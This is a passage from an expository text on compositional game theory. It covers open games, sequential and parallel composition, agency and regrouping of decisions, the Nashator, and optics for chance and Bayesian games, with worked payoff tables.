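Hedges calls categories with the one-way rule teleological, a name that Viktor Winschel suggested. The name refers to Aristotle's final cause, the purpose for which something happens, because the backward wires represent agents pursuing goals. Hedges also proved that we can stretch and rearrange a diagram without changing the game it represents, as long as no wire bends the forbidden way. We can slide a function around a permitted bend, since converting an outcome before feeding it back gives the same result as converting it afterwards. But economists would consider some games equivalent even though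 no rearrangement turns one game's diagram into the other's. For example, doubling every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes the function in the payoff box but leaves each player's best responses unchanged.

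## Composing games in sequence and in parallel

Ghani and colleagues give one rule for joining open games side by side, when the players move at the same time, and another for joining them end to end, when the players in one game respond to the other. Each rule specifies the four parts of the joint game. The strategy profiles, play function and coplay function follow almost directly from the two smaller games. The fourth part, the best response relation, is harder to define because we know only the context of the joint game and have to derive a separate context for each smaller one.

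### Side by side

Let G have the type (X₁, S₁) → (Y₁, R₁) and H the type (X₂, S₂) → (Y₂, R₂). The joint game, written G ⊗ H, has the type (X₁ × X₂, S₁ × S₂) → (Y₁ × Y₂, R₁ × R₂). It consists of

- strategy profiles: all pairs (σ, τ), with σ from G and τ from H
- play: (P_G(σ, x₁), P_H(τ, x₂))
- coplay: (C_G(σ, x₁, r₁), C_H(τ, x₂, r₂))
- best response: in the context ((x₁, x₂), *k*), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if σ′ is a best response to σ in G in the context (x₁, *k*₁), and τ′ is a best response to τ in H in the context (x₂, *k*₂).

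The two new continuations are

- *k*₁(y₁) = the first component of *k*(y₁, P_H(τ, x₂))
- *k*₂(y₂) = the second component of *k*(P_G(σ, x₁), y₂).

A profile for the joint game covers every decision in G and H. In the play and coplay lines, each game uses only its own observation and utility. *Compositional modelling of network games* (Di Lavore, Hedges and Sobociński, 2021) therefore describes the two games as independent, with no connections between them.

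G and H interact only through *k*, which takes both moves and returns both utilities. To find the utility of a move y₁ to the players in G, we compute H's move under τ, put both moves into *k*, and keep G's utility. This gives *k*₁, a continuation for G alone. If G and H are single decisions without observations, the calculation is again the Nash product. The new rule also works when G and H each contain many players.

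In this example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Here *k* is the payoff table, and we can write out each player's continuation for each profile.

| Profile | Player 1's payoffs from A and B | Player 2's payoffs from A and B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
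| (A, A) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | (A, A) |
| (A, B) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | (B, A) |
| (B, A) | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | (A, B) |
| (B, B) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | (B, B) |

The profiles (A, A) and (B, B) are each a best response to themselves, so they are the game's pure equilibria, in which no player randomises. The other two profiles, (A, B) and (B, A), are best responses to each other. If the players have chosen differently and each expects the other not to change, both switch and their choices still differ.

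Hedges explains in *Morphisms of open games* that if we instead fixed each player's continuation in advance, a pair of solutions would be guaranteed to be an equilibrium only for the payoff function (*k*₁(y₁), *k*₂(y₂)). Under that function, neither player's payoff depends on the other's move, so the game is just two separate maximisation problems. In the rule above, *k*₁ changes with τ and *k*₂ with σ, as the table shows.

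### One after the other

For H to follow G, their types have to match. If G has the type (X, S) → (Y, R), then H must have a type of the form (Y, R) → (Z, Q), because H observes the moves that G produces and returns the values that the players in G treat as utility. The joint game, written H ∘ G, has the type (X, S) → (Z, Q) and consists of

- strategy profiles: all pairs (σ, τ), with σ from G and τ from H
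- play: P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x))
- coplay: C_G(σ, x, C_H(τ, P_G(σ, x), q))
- best response: in the context (x, *k*), the pair (σ′, τ′) is a best response to (σ, τ) if σ′ is a best response to σ in G in the context (x, *k*′), and τ′ is a best response to τ in H in the context (P_G(σ, x), *k*).

Here the new continuation is

*k*′(y) = C_H(τ, y, *k*(P_H(τ, y))).

The play and coplay lines join G to H as we joined the mill to the bakery, except that both lines now also depend on strategies.

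The formula for *k*′ is the earlier rule for a lens followed by a continuation, applied to H with its players' strategies fixed at τ. If G produces y, H turns it into P_H(τ, y), *k* gives the value of that result, and H's coplay function converts that value into what H returns to G.

We need *k*′(y) for every y, including moves that σ never leads to, because the players in G have to compare their options. The players in H face a single state, P_G(σ, x), which G produces when its players follow σ.

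Now suppose player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. G is player 1's decision, and H contains player 2's decision. H also copies player 1's move, giving one copy to player 2 and passing the other on. The payoff table needs both moves, and joining games in sequence would otherwise hide the first move from everything after H. When player 1 chooses y, H produces the pair (y, τ(y)). When the payoffs come back, player 2 receives one and H returns the other to player 1. If H were only player 2's decision, player 1 would get no utility, because a bare decision returns nothing to whatever came before it.

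When *k* is the payoff table, *k*′(y) is player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses y and player 2 chooses τ(y). Player 2 has four strategies.

| Player 2's strategy | *k*′(A) | *k*′(B) | Player 1 accepts | Does player 2 accept the strategy after that move? | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 2 | 0 | A | yes: A earns 1, B earns 0 | A with "always A" |
| always B | 0 | 1 | B | yes: B earns 2, A earns 0 | B with "always B" |
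| copy | 2 | 1 | A | yes: A earns 1, B earns 0 | A with "copy" |
| do the opposite | 0 | 0 | A or B | no: copying would earn 1 after A and 2 after B | none |

Two of the three equilibria rest on empty threats, since "always A" and "always B" each include a reply that player 2 would not want to give. The rule allows them because, as with the farmer's plan for a wet summer, it ignores replies to moves that player 1 doesn't make. *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier sequential rule, which required τ to be acceptable after every move that G could produce. Under that rule, only A with "copy" would remain. Hedges had to give up a rule of this kind because it is incompatible with the parallel rule.

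The profile in which player 1 chooses B and player 2 copies is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would rather choose A, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Player 2's best responses are the strategies that answer B with B, namely "copy" and "always B". The best response relation links this profile to two others, A with "copy" and A with "always B". Only the first is an equilibrium. The relation can link a profile to one that is not an equilibrium because each player responds to the old profile, not to the other player's new strategy.

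### Best responses first, equilibria last

Games compose through the best response relation over all contexts, so neither calculation began with the equilibria of the parts. We carry this relation through every step of building the game, and look for profiles that are best responses to themselves only when the game is complete.

In the last table, for instance, player 2's strategy determines which pair of payoffs player 1 faces. To fill in the table, we had to know how player 1 would respond to each of four pairs: (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1), and (0, 0).

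In *The game semantics of game theory*, Hedges records slightly less information, namely which profiles are equilibria in each context. This is enough because we can set σ′ = σ and τ′ = τ in both rules. A pair is then an equilibrium of the joint game exactly when each half is an equilibrium of its own game in the context derived for it. So composing games still requires knowing the equilibria of each game in every context.

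Hedges treats the context as an environment and illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Samson Abramsky. When Tom, Tim and Tony talk in a room, Tom's environment consists of Tim and Tony, while Tim's consists of Tom and Tony. The composition rules determine each participant's environment from what everyone in it is doing.

We can cover every context without listing them all. With whole-number payoffs from 0 to 3, one player with two moves has 16 possible continuations, but two such players moving at the same time have 16⁴ = 65,536. In practice we ask about one context, and the composition rules give the contexts in which to check the smaller games.

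So we can build any of these games from parts, but we can't always solve them part by part. Di Lavore and colleagues compare this with optimisation problems, where solutions to smaller problems can be combined into a solution to the whole only if the problem has optimal substructure. In their example where this works, the players are points in a network, and each wants to make the same choice as most of their neighbours. Cutting up the network in a suitable way gives a recipe for the game's equilibria. Many games have no such recipe, but Di Lavore and colleagues argue that even then, modellers benefit from being able to change one part of a system while keeping the analysis of the rest.

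### Drawing the two games

The simultaneous version has the same string diagram as the prisoner's dilemma, with the two players' boxes one above the other, but its payoff box contains a different table.

In the sequential version, player 1's box is to the left of player 2's. The wire carrying player 1's move splits at a dot, which stands for the copying function. One branch enters player 2's box, and the other goes past it to the payoff box, which also receives player 2's move. Two payoff wires bend back to the left, one to player 2 and the other past player 2 to player 1.

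Hedges also draws a more general diagram, with a small box *f* on the branch between the dot and player 2. Player 2 then sees *f*(y) instead of y. If *f* returns its input unchanged, we can replace it with a plain wire, and player 2 sees y itself. If player 1 had a third move C, *f* might return only whether the move was A, so that player 2 couldn't tell B from C. In a game tree, a modeller would mark the branches for B and C as indistinguishable.

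At the other extreme, *f* deletes its input. Copying something and deleting one of the copies is the same as leaving it alone, so the dot and *f* cancel, and we can slide the boxes to get the simultaneous diagram. The game therefore counts as simultaneous even if Player 2 chooses a week later, as long as no information arrives in the meantime.

Without the observation, player 2 has only two strategies, which correspond to "always A" and "always B". The resulting simultaneous game has the equilibria (A, A) and (B, B). When we restore the observation, these become A with "always A" and B with "always B", which are still equilibria, and A with "copy" is another. More generally, in games of this kind, if (x, y) is a pure Nash equilibrium when neither player observes anything, then x with "always y" is a Nash equilibrium when player 2 can observe player 1.

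The diagrams show who knows what and who receives which payoff, but not how the players will behave. Hedges calls it a common and reasonable complaint that a string diagram contains no information about equilibria. Finding them still requires a calculation, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand.

### One monopolist, two competitors

The game between the tyre monopolist and the two car makers uses both rules. In the diagram, the monopolist's box is on the left, and the wire carrying the tyre price splits into three. Two branches lead to the car makers, whose boxes are one above the other, and the third goes directly to the payoff box. The payoff box also takes in the two quantities of cars, and three profit wires run back from it, one to each car maker and one past them to the monopolist.

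Hedges, Shprits and colleagues give a numerical version of this game. If the car makers build q₁ and q₂ cars, cars sell for *a* − *b*(q₁ + q₂), and each car needs one unit of the monopolist's product, at price *p*. Let *a* = 24 and *b* = 1. For car maker 1, we hold the rival's quantity fixed, as the parallel rule requires, and obtain the continuation

*k*₁(q₁) = (24 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ − *p*q₁.

This is highest at q₁ = (24 − *p* − q₂)/2. The same is true for car maker 2 with the roles exchanged, and both conditions hold when each builds (24 − *p*)/3 cars.

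For the monopolist, we hold the car makers' strategies fixed, as the sequential rule requires. If they respond to every price in the way just described, the continuation is

*k*′(*p*) = 2*p*(24 − *p*)/3,

which is highest at *p* = 12. Each car maker then builds 4 cars and earns 16, and the monopolist earns 96. In general, the price is *a*/2 and each quantity is (*a* − *p*)/3*b*.

Under the sequential rule of Ghani and colleagues, this is one of many equilibria. Suppose the car makers plan to build 6 cars each if the monopolist charges 6, and none if it charges anything else. The monopolist then earns 72 at a price of 6 and nothing at any other price, and building 6 cars each is the right response to a price of 6. The car makers would earn 36 each.

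Hedges and colleagues use the example to show how building games this way helps economists. The usual model of two competing producers treats the cost of materials as a constant, which the diagram shows as a box with no inputs. The modeller can replace that box with the monopolist's price without changing the rest of the model. The modeller can also draw one box around the car makers and the car market, which the monopolist can treat as a single function from prices to revenue, as the farmer did with the mill and everything after it.

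The same freedom helps when only the timing changes. If the tyre price stays at 12 but car maker 2 sees how many cars car maker 1 builds before choosing its own quantity, the wiring between the players changes and the box that calculates profits stays the same. If car maker 2 responds optimally to every quantity, it builds (12 − q₁)/2 cars, and the continuation for car maker 1 is q₁(12 − q₁)/2. Car maker 1 now builds 6 cars instead of 4, car maker 2 builds 3, and their profits change from 16 each to 18 and 9.

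### Agreement with ordinary game theory

To be useful to economists, a new definition of a game should preserve the answers to old problems. Ghani and colleagues state two theorems to this effect. In the first, single decisions without observations are composed in parallel. For any number of players and any payoff function, the resulting open game has the same strategy profiles and best response relation as the ordinary simultaneous game, and so the same pure Nash equilibria. The second theorem gives the same result for sequential games of perfect information, in which players move once each in a fixed order and see all earlier moves. Hedges's thesis also covers simultaneous games in which players randomise.

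Hedges proves both theorems in *Morphisms of open games* by adding one player at a time. Suppose the first theorem holds for *n* players, and one more decision is placed in parallel with them. The parallel rule then requires the first *n* players to respond optimally with the new player's move fixed, and the new player to respond optimally with the other *n* moves fixed. Together these are the ordinary condition for *n* + 1 players. The second theorem's proof follows the same plan, but the earlier players' continuation already includes the new player's response to each of their moves.

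The theorems show that the two rules are faithful to Nash equilibrium, but the rules also commit the modeller to it. An economist can draw a game tree first and decide afterwards whether to look for Nash equilibria, subgame perfect equilibria or something else. With open games, Nash equilibrium is part of the description from the start, because both rules let the players in one part act as if they knew the strategies in the other. Using a different solution concept requires changing the rules or adding to them.

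Which stages of a game we join first makes no difference. In a game with three stages, we can join the first two and then add the third, or join the last two and then put the first in front. The first way produces strategy profiles of the form ((σ, τ), υ) and the second produces (σ, (τ, υ)), which is one reason the theory disregards the names of strategy profiles.

Ghani and colleagues' second theorem assumes that each player has the same set of moves whatever happened before, so they do not claim that two operations are enough for every game. Many games break this assumption. In an example from Hedges, a company decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, the game ends and it gets 0. If it enters, it and the established company simultaneously choose to fight or accommodate each other. A modeller could make the game fit the assumption by adding dummy moves with large penalties. Hedges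 instead adds a third operation, external choice, which combines two games and plays one or the other depending on the earlier move. After entry, the only equilibrium is for both companies to accommodate, which gives the newcomer 3. Coplay returns 0 for staying out and 3 for entering, so the newcomer enters.

*Game Petri Nets* (2026) starts from this kind of branching. Each game sits at a place in a network, and its outcome is a token that enables other games. The paper treats open games as complementary because they can describe how information flows within each game. Another approach nests one game inside another. For example, the value of a game about a physical system becomes part of the payoffs in a game about that system's computer security.

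## One agent with several decisions

Ghani and colleagues build open games from decisions, each with its own maximiser. Their definition has a set of strategy profiles but no list of players, so it doesn't record whether two decisions belong to the same person. For example, it doesn't show that someone who plays two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma makes both decisions with one aim.

That is how the prisoner's dilemma could count as equal to a game in which one person picks a number from 1 to 4, even though the two suspects do worse than they could have and the single player gets the best available result. The more elaborate versions of the theory that distinguish the two games still don't add any players. You can't tell from a list of profiles and best responses whose strategy changes between (C, C) and (D, C).

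### A tree with three decisions

The missing players also affect predictions, because the composition rules test each decision while holding all the others fixed. This is the wrong test if one agent can change two decisions at once. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a small game tree in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*. Player 1 picks L or R. If player 1 picks L, player 2 then picks L or R. If player 1 picks R, player 3 makes that second choice instead.

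| Player 1 picks | Next move | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| L | Player 2 picks L | 1, 3, 1 |
| L | Player 2 picks R | 4, 0, 4 |
| R | Player 3 picks L | 0, 0, 0 |
| R | Player 3 picks R | 8, 5, 8 |

Suppose all three players plan to pick L, which we write as (L, L, L). Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to R, because player 3 would then pick L. Player 2 gets 3 and would get 0 by switching. Player 3 never moves in this case, so a change of plan would not change player 3's payoff. Therefore (L, L, L) is a Nash equilibrium.

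Now let players 1 and 3 be the same agent. This agent has four strategies, each combining a first move with a plan for what to do after R. When player 2 plays L, the strategies give the agent the following payoffs.

| First move | Plan after R | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | 1 |
| L | R | 1 |
| R | L | 0 |
| R | R | 8 |

Changing only the first move lowers the payoff to 0, and changing only the later plan leaves it at 1. Changing both raises it to 8, so (L, L, L) is no longer an equilibrium.

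Players 1 and 3 receive the same payoff at every end of the tree, so their interests never conflict. They stay at a payoff of 1 because players in a Nash equilibrium can't change their strategies together.

Subgame perfection would also exclude (L, L, L), because player 3 would rather pick R if asked to move. But it doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose two people choose A or B at the same time, and each gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and subgame perfection can't rule it out because the game has no smaller subgames. But a single agent making both choices would pick B both times.

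### Attaching the players last

Capucci and colleagues solve this by splitting a game into an arena and its players. The arena contains the rules and the flow of information, without anyone's preferences. An arena from (X, S) to (Y, R) has a set Σ of strategy profiles, a set W of rewards, and two functions:

- play: Σ × X → Y
- coplay: Σ × X × R → W × S.

Unlike an open game, an arena has no best response relation, and its coplay function returns both a reward for the arena's own players and coutility for earlier stages. In diagrams, the strategy and reward wires attach to the top of the box, and the wires to earlier and later stages attach to its sides.

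Fixing a context turns the arena into a function from Σ to W that gives the reward for each strategy profile. This function is a valuation, so the modeller can attach a selection function, and the profiles it selects are the equilibria. With several players, each has a strategy set, a reward and a selection function, and the Nash product combines the selection functions. Capucci and colleagues call the result an open game with agency. The Institute for Categorical Cybernetics describes such games as parametrised lenses weighted by selection functions.

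When we join arenas, each decision has its own pair of wires at the top. Regrouping then assigns each pair to a player. If two decisions go to the same player, each of that player's strategies combines one strategy for each decision, and the reward is a pair. Regrouping keeps the same strategy profiles, so the tree has eight whether its decisions are divided among three players or two. Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma joined end to end have four players, and regrouping turns them back into two.

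A player with a pair of rewards can't use argmax until they are combined into a single number. The modeller combines them by placing another lens above the arena. Its forward map leaves the strategies unchanged, and its backward map adds up the rewards. Capucci and colleagues use the term reparametrisation for placing any lens above the arena that turns new strategies into old ones and old rewards into new ones. Regrouping is a special case in which the lens only rearranges the wires.

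In *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics*, Capucci and colleagues use this method to give one agent both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. The arena stays the same, but the only solution changes from (D, D) with two separate argmax functions to (C, C) with one argmax applied to the sum of the payoffs.

Adding the payoffs is only one way to combine them. In slides for the talk *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) also mention taking the larger reward or keeping only the second, for an agent that uses one strategy at several points. The three rules give different answers when one agent makes both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma.

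| Agent's reward | (C, C) | (C, D) | (D, C) | (D, D) | Agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | (C, C) |
| Larger payoff | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | (C, D) and (D, C) |
| Second payoff only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | (C, D) |

This is why the selection functions come last. We can't tell from two finished argmax functions, one for each suspect, which row a combined agent would choose. Capucci and colleagues conclude that preferences do not compose in general, and advise modellers to build the whole arena before attaching preferences. The drawback is that a modeller can't always reuse a finished game as part of a larger one. If someone in the finished game also acts elsewhere in the larger one, the modeller has to return to the arena and reattach the preferences.

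### Forcing the same choice twice

An agent that can't tell several decision points apart has to choose the same move at each. In a game tree, economists group such points into an information set. Capucci and colleagues model this constraint with a lens called clone. Its forward map turns one move *m* into the pair (*m*, *m*), and its backward map passes the reward on unchanged.

In their example, player 1 picks L or R, and player 2 then picks *a* or *b*.

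| | Player 2 picks *a* | Player 2 picks *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks L | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks R | 5, 2 | 0, 2 |

If player 2 can see player 1's move, one equilibrium has player 1 picking L and player 2 planning *a* after L and *b* after R. Player 1 gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to R. Cloning removes this equilibrium because it leaves player 2 with only two strategies, "always *a*" and "always *b*". Player 1 then picks R in every equilibrium. Capucci and colleagues call (R, *a*) the only one, but (R, *b*) is also an equilibrium under their payoffs, because player 2 gets 2 from either move after R and player 1 gets 0 from either move against *b*.

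Regrouping gives one agent several free choices, whereas cloning gives it one choice that takes effect several times. For example, if an agent makes two moves and earns 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, regrouping lets it earn 1 by picking A and then B. Cloning makes the two moves identical, so the agent always earns 0. Two copies of one AI model might fit either description.

The slides use the broader term "tying", which also covers a player who must follow the same strategy in every round of a repeated game. Joining separate arenas never produces a tied one, because the strategies of the parts remain independent. The slides describe this as "agency is non-local", meaning that the link between an agent's decisions can cross any number of stages, and the wires between neighbouring stages don't show it.

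### Choosing which game to play

Modelling a tree also requires a way to represent different moves leading to different games. Hedges used external choice for this in the example of the company deciding whether to enter a market, and Capucci and colleagues define the operation for arenas. The environment determines which of several arenas is played, so the players need a strategy for each. If one arena has four strategy profiles and another has three, their external choice has 4 × 3 = 12. All the arenas must receive the same type of utility from what follows.

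With internal choice, the players inside decide which arena to play, so they need a strategy only for that one. The same two arenas now give 4 + 3 = 7 possibilities.

Internal choice raises the question of which player decides. Capucci and colleagues find no general answer, so the modeller has to settle the question with another lens above the arena. In their voting example, each player votes for an arena and prepares a strategy for every arena. The lens selects the arena with a majority and discards the strategies for the others. If there is no majority, it selects a default, such as an arena in which everyone receives a penalty.

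### From game trees to arenas

With these operations, Capucci and colleagues can translate any finite game tree that has no chance moves:

1. Turn each end of the tree into an arena without decisions.
2. Working back from the ends, turn each branching point into a decision followed by an external choice between the arenas for its branches.
3. Regroup the decisions so that each player has all of their own.
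4. If the tree has information sets, clone the moves within each set.
5. Give each player an argmax over whole strategies, and use the payoffs at the ends of the tree as the continuation.

For the tree with three decisions, the arena is player 1's decision followed by an external choice between player 2's and player 3's decisions. The arena's output is one of four paths. We can make players 1 and 3 the same agent by changing only the regrouping.

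Capucci and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the translated game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the tree. Hedges's thesis took eight pages to prove a similar result for trees in which everyone sees all earlier moves, and the result for trees with information sets is new. Unlike the 2018 theorem on sequential games, the new theorem doesn't require each player to move once and always have the same options. The proof doesn't cover subgame perfect equilibrium or infinite trees.

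The translation isn't always the best way to write a game down. When player 2 can't see player 1's move, the translation creates a copy of player 2's decision for each of the two branches, then links the copies. A modeller starting from scratch would put the two players' decisions side by side.

### The Nashator

In *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games*, Capucci criticises this construction for containing no agents. The selection functions only label the strategy wires, and the search for equilibria happens outside the game. In the study of narrative, "diegetic" describes whatever exists within the world of a story, and Capucci aims to bring the players' reasoning into the game in the same sense.

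In this version, each player is a lens above the arena. Its forward map sends the player's current strategy into the game. Its backward map takes a payoff function, which gives the payoff of every strategy the player could have used, and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. This is why Capucci sends whole payoff functions backward.

If two players act in the same arena, the function that comes back covers every combination of their strategies. A map that Capucci calls the Nashator splits it into one function for each player. Let σ and τ be the current strategies and *u* the payoff function. The Nashator is

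(σ, τ, *u*) ↦ (*u*(–, τ), *u*(σ, –)).

In the tree, suppose player 2 always plays L. Let σ be the first move and τ the plan after R, both currently L. The function *u* contains the four payoffs listed earlier (1, 1, 0 and 8). The Nashator gives player 1 a payoff of 1 for L and 0 for R, and gives player 3 a payoff of 1 for either move. Neither function includes the payoff of 8, so neither player has a reason to switch. An agent that receives *u* before the Nashator splits it finds the 8 and changes both moves.

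The Nash product is now made of three simpler steps. The Nashator splits the payoff function, the players' selection functions act in parallel, and the last step collects every combination of the strategies they accept. Together, they map a strategy profile to the set of its best responses. The 2018 definition had to include this mapping as a separate part. For games in normal form, Capucci proves that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it belongs to its own set of best responses. The construction closely resembles how gradient-based learning adjusts a neural network.

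The order in which a modeller builds the game determines who counts as one player. In a game with two stages and one decision in each, if the modeller joins the stages and then adds the backward flow, the payoff function covers pairs of strategies, and whoever receives it acts as a coalition, a group that chooses jointly. If the modeller adds the backward flow to each stage before joining them, the Nashator is already built in, and the game has two separate players.

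This causes trouble when player 1 moves in the first and third stages and player 2 moves in the second. Building the stages separately would turn player 1 into two players. Capucci instead builds all three together, copies player 1's strategy into both of that player's stages, then uses the Nashator to separate player 1 from player 2. The modeller therefore can't finish the first stage without knowing that its player will return in the third, so the parts lose some of the independence that makes open games attractive.

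The Nashator can always split a coalition in this standard way, but no standard map forms one. Capucci explains that the members must first agree on how to divide their payoffs, which they could do in many ways. The split also loses information. Changing the 8 in the tree to 100 would leave the two functions at (L, L) unchanged, so nobody could reconstruct *u* from them.

### Who counts as one agent

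In both versions, the modeller decides where one agent ends and another begins. Capucci and colleagues remark in a footnote to *Towards foundations of categorical cybernetics* that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself.

Grouping the three decisions in the tree in every possible way shows how much depends on this. In the table, we assume that an agent with several decisions maximises the sum of the payoffs attached to them. Each profile lists the moves at decisions 1, 2 and 3.

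| Grouping | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Three separate agents | (L, L, L), (R, L, R), (R, R, R) |
| One agent makes decisions 1 and 3 | (R, L, R), (R, R, R) |
| One agent makes decisions 1 and 2 | (L, L, L), (L, R, L), (R, L, R), (R, R, R) |
| One agent makes decisions 2 and 3 | (L, L, L), (L, R, L), (R, L, R), (R, R, R) |
| One agent makes all three | (R, L, R), (R, R, R) |

Merging agents can add equilibria as well as remove them. When player 2 is a separate agent, (L, R, L) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 gets 0 and would get 3 by switching to L. But if one agent makes decisions 1 and 2, its payoffs sum to 4 whether it plays L or R at decision 2, so it has no reason to switch.

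Open games with agency make the grouping of decisions into agents explicit and let a modeller change it without changing the rules, but they don't provide a way to find the right grouping. Behaviour can rule some groupings out. Play settling at (L, L, L), with payoffs of 1, 3 and 1, would be evidence against a single agent making decisions 1 and 3. The payoffs 8, 5 and 8 are possible in equilibrium under all five groupings, so an observer who saw only those payoffs couldn't tell whether the game had one agent or three.

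## Chance, private information and repeated play

In every open game so far, players have made definite moves, nothing has happened by chance, and everyone has known everyone else's payoffs. Few real situations are like this. Bidders in an auction don't know what the others are willing to pay, and the buyer of a used car knows less about it than the seller does. An obvious way to include chance is to let the two maps of a lens return probabilities instead of definite values. Bolt (2019), in *Probability and nondeterminism in compositional game theory*, recalls that the problem seemed straightforward, but that finding a first working definition took about six months.

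### Why lenses fail with random moves

Suppose a merchant sends out a ship that arrives or sinks with equal probability. The cargo sells for 100 if the ship arrives, and an insurer pays 100 if it sinks, so the merchant gets 100 either way. We can try to build this from three lenses:

- The voyage decides at random whether the ship arrives, and passes any money back to the merchant.
- The insurance passes the ship's fate on to the market, and adds 100 to the money that comes back if the ship sank.
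- The market returns 100 for a ship that arrived and 0 for one that sank.

The rule for joining lenses computes the first lens's output, *v*(*x*), once on the way forward and again on the way back. If *v* is random, each computation is a separate draw. If we join the voyage to the insurance and then add the market, the sale depends on one draw and the insurance payment on the other.

| Draw used for the sale | Draw used for the insurance | Sale | Insurance | Merchant gets |
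|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrives | arrives | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| arrives | sinks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| sinks | arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sinks | sinks | 0 | 100 | 100 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the merchant now seems to be gambling. But if we join the insurance to the market first, the two together give 100 for either outcome of the voyage, and adding the voyage then gives the right answer. The result therefore depends on the order in which we join the lenses, which is not allowed in a category. Bolt and colleagues trace the failure to copying. Lenses work only if running a process once and copying the result is the same as running it twice, which is true only of processes without randomness.

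The backward map needs a record of what happened on the way forward. The observed state doesn't provide that record, because the ship set out in the same way whether it later arrived or sank.

### A memory between the two passes

Bolt and colleagues replace lenses with optics, a generalisation that they take from the mathematician Mitchell Riley. An optic from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of

- a set A of possible memories
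- a forward map X → D(A × Y)
- a backward map A × R → D(S).

Here D(S) is the set of probability distributions over S that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. For the voyage and the insurance together, A contains "arrived" and "sank". The forward map makes one draw and puts the result in both the output and the memory. The backward map reads the memory and adds the insurance payment if the ship sank, so the merchant always gets 100.

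Nothing outside the optic can access the memory, so its exact form doesn't matter. The forward map could store "sank", or convert it to "the insurer owes 100" and store that. Two optics count as the same if they differ only in whether such a conversion happens before storing or after reading. Without randomness, optics are equivalent to lenses, because the forward map can store its whole input.

Contexts also need a memory. Bolt and colleagues first tried a distribution over X together with a random function from Y to R. This failed when three games with correlated observations were placed side by side, because the context of one game could lose the correlation between the other two, depending on how the modeller had grouped them. Their final version of a context consists of a set Θ of unobserved states, a joint distribution over Θ × X, and a function Θ × Y → D(R). For someone buying a used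 car, X might contain the asking price and Θ the car's quality. The joint distribution records how price and quality are correlated, and the payoff from buying depends on the quality.

A player in this setting has a strategy that gives a probability distribution over moves for each observation. After observing *x*, the player updates their beliefs about the unobserved state θ by Bayes' rule:

*p*(θ | *x*) = *p*(θ, *x*) / Σ *p*(θ′, *x*),

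where the sum runs over all states θ′. The player accepts a strategy if it maximises expected payoff after every observation that has positive probability. This is stricter than the rule for plain decisions, where the context contained only one observation. The farmer who accepted "sell if dry, feed if wet" at 2.50 a loaf would reject it if both kinds of summer were possible.

In an example from Bolt and colleagues, two coins are biased towards the same side, and each lands on that side 75% of the time. The favoured side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A player tosses one coin, sees heads, and has to guess how the other landed. The other coin also landed heads with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 5/8, so the player guesses heads. The context has to preserve the correlation between the coins, because otherwise the player could learn nothing about the second coin from the first.

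### A game with a privately known type

The economist John Harsanyi modelled private information as a chance move. At the start of the game, this move assigns each player a type, which contains whatever only that player knows. Everyone knows the distribution of types, called the common prior, but each player sees only their own type. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy maximises their expected payoff for every type they might have, given their updated beliefs and the other players' strategies.

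Bolt and colleagues describe a game between an employer and a job applicant, who is talented with probability 1/10. The applicant knows whether they are talented and decides whether to go to university. The employer sees only that decision and pays a wage of 2 or 1. University does not increase talent, but it costs untalented applicants more. Suppose the cost is 0.5 for a talented applicant and 1.5 for an untalented one. Suppose also that the employer's payoff is 1 if it pays 2 to a talented applicant or 1 to an untalented one, and 0 otherwise.

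| Applicant | University, wage 2 | University, wage 1 | No university, wage 2 | No university, wage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talented | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Untalented | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, only talented applicants go to university, and the employer pays graduates 2 and everyone else 1. A talented applicant gets 1.5 and would get 1 by staying away, while an untalented applicant gets 1 and would get 0.5 by going. The employer can tell an applicant's type from their decision.

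In another equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the employer would pay everyone 1. The employer learns nothing from an applicant's lack of a degree, so the applicant is still untalented with probability 9/10 and a wage of 1 is the better choice. Because nobody graduates, applying Bayes' rule to graduates would mean dividing by zero, and the equilibrium condition doesn't restrict what the employer plans to pay them.

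The string diagram starts with a box for chance. The wire carrying the applicant's talent splits, with one branch going to the applicant and the other to the payoff box. Only the applicant's decision reaches the employer.

Bolt and colleagues prove that they can turn any Bayesian game in Harsanyi's sense into an open game with the same best response relation, and therefore the same Bayesian Nash equilibria. Players in a Bayesian game learn their types and then act simultaneously, as in a sealed-bid auction. A second theorem covers game trees in which chance moves first, every path has the same length, and each level belongs to one player with the same number of options throughout. The game between the employer and the applicant has this form. Other trees need dummy moves with bad payoffs, which Bolt and colleagues call unsatisfactory. They present the theorem as evidence of what open games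 can express, not as a practical translation. Capucci and colleagues can translate finite trees of any shape, but only without chance moves.

### Mixed strategies without optics

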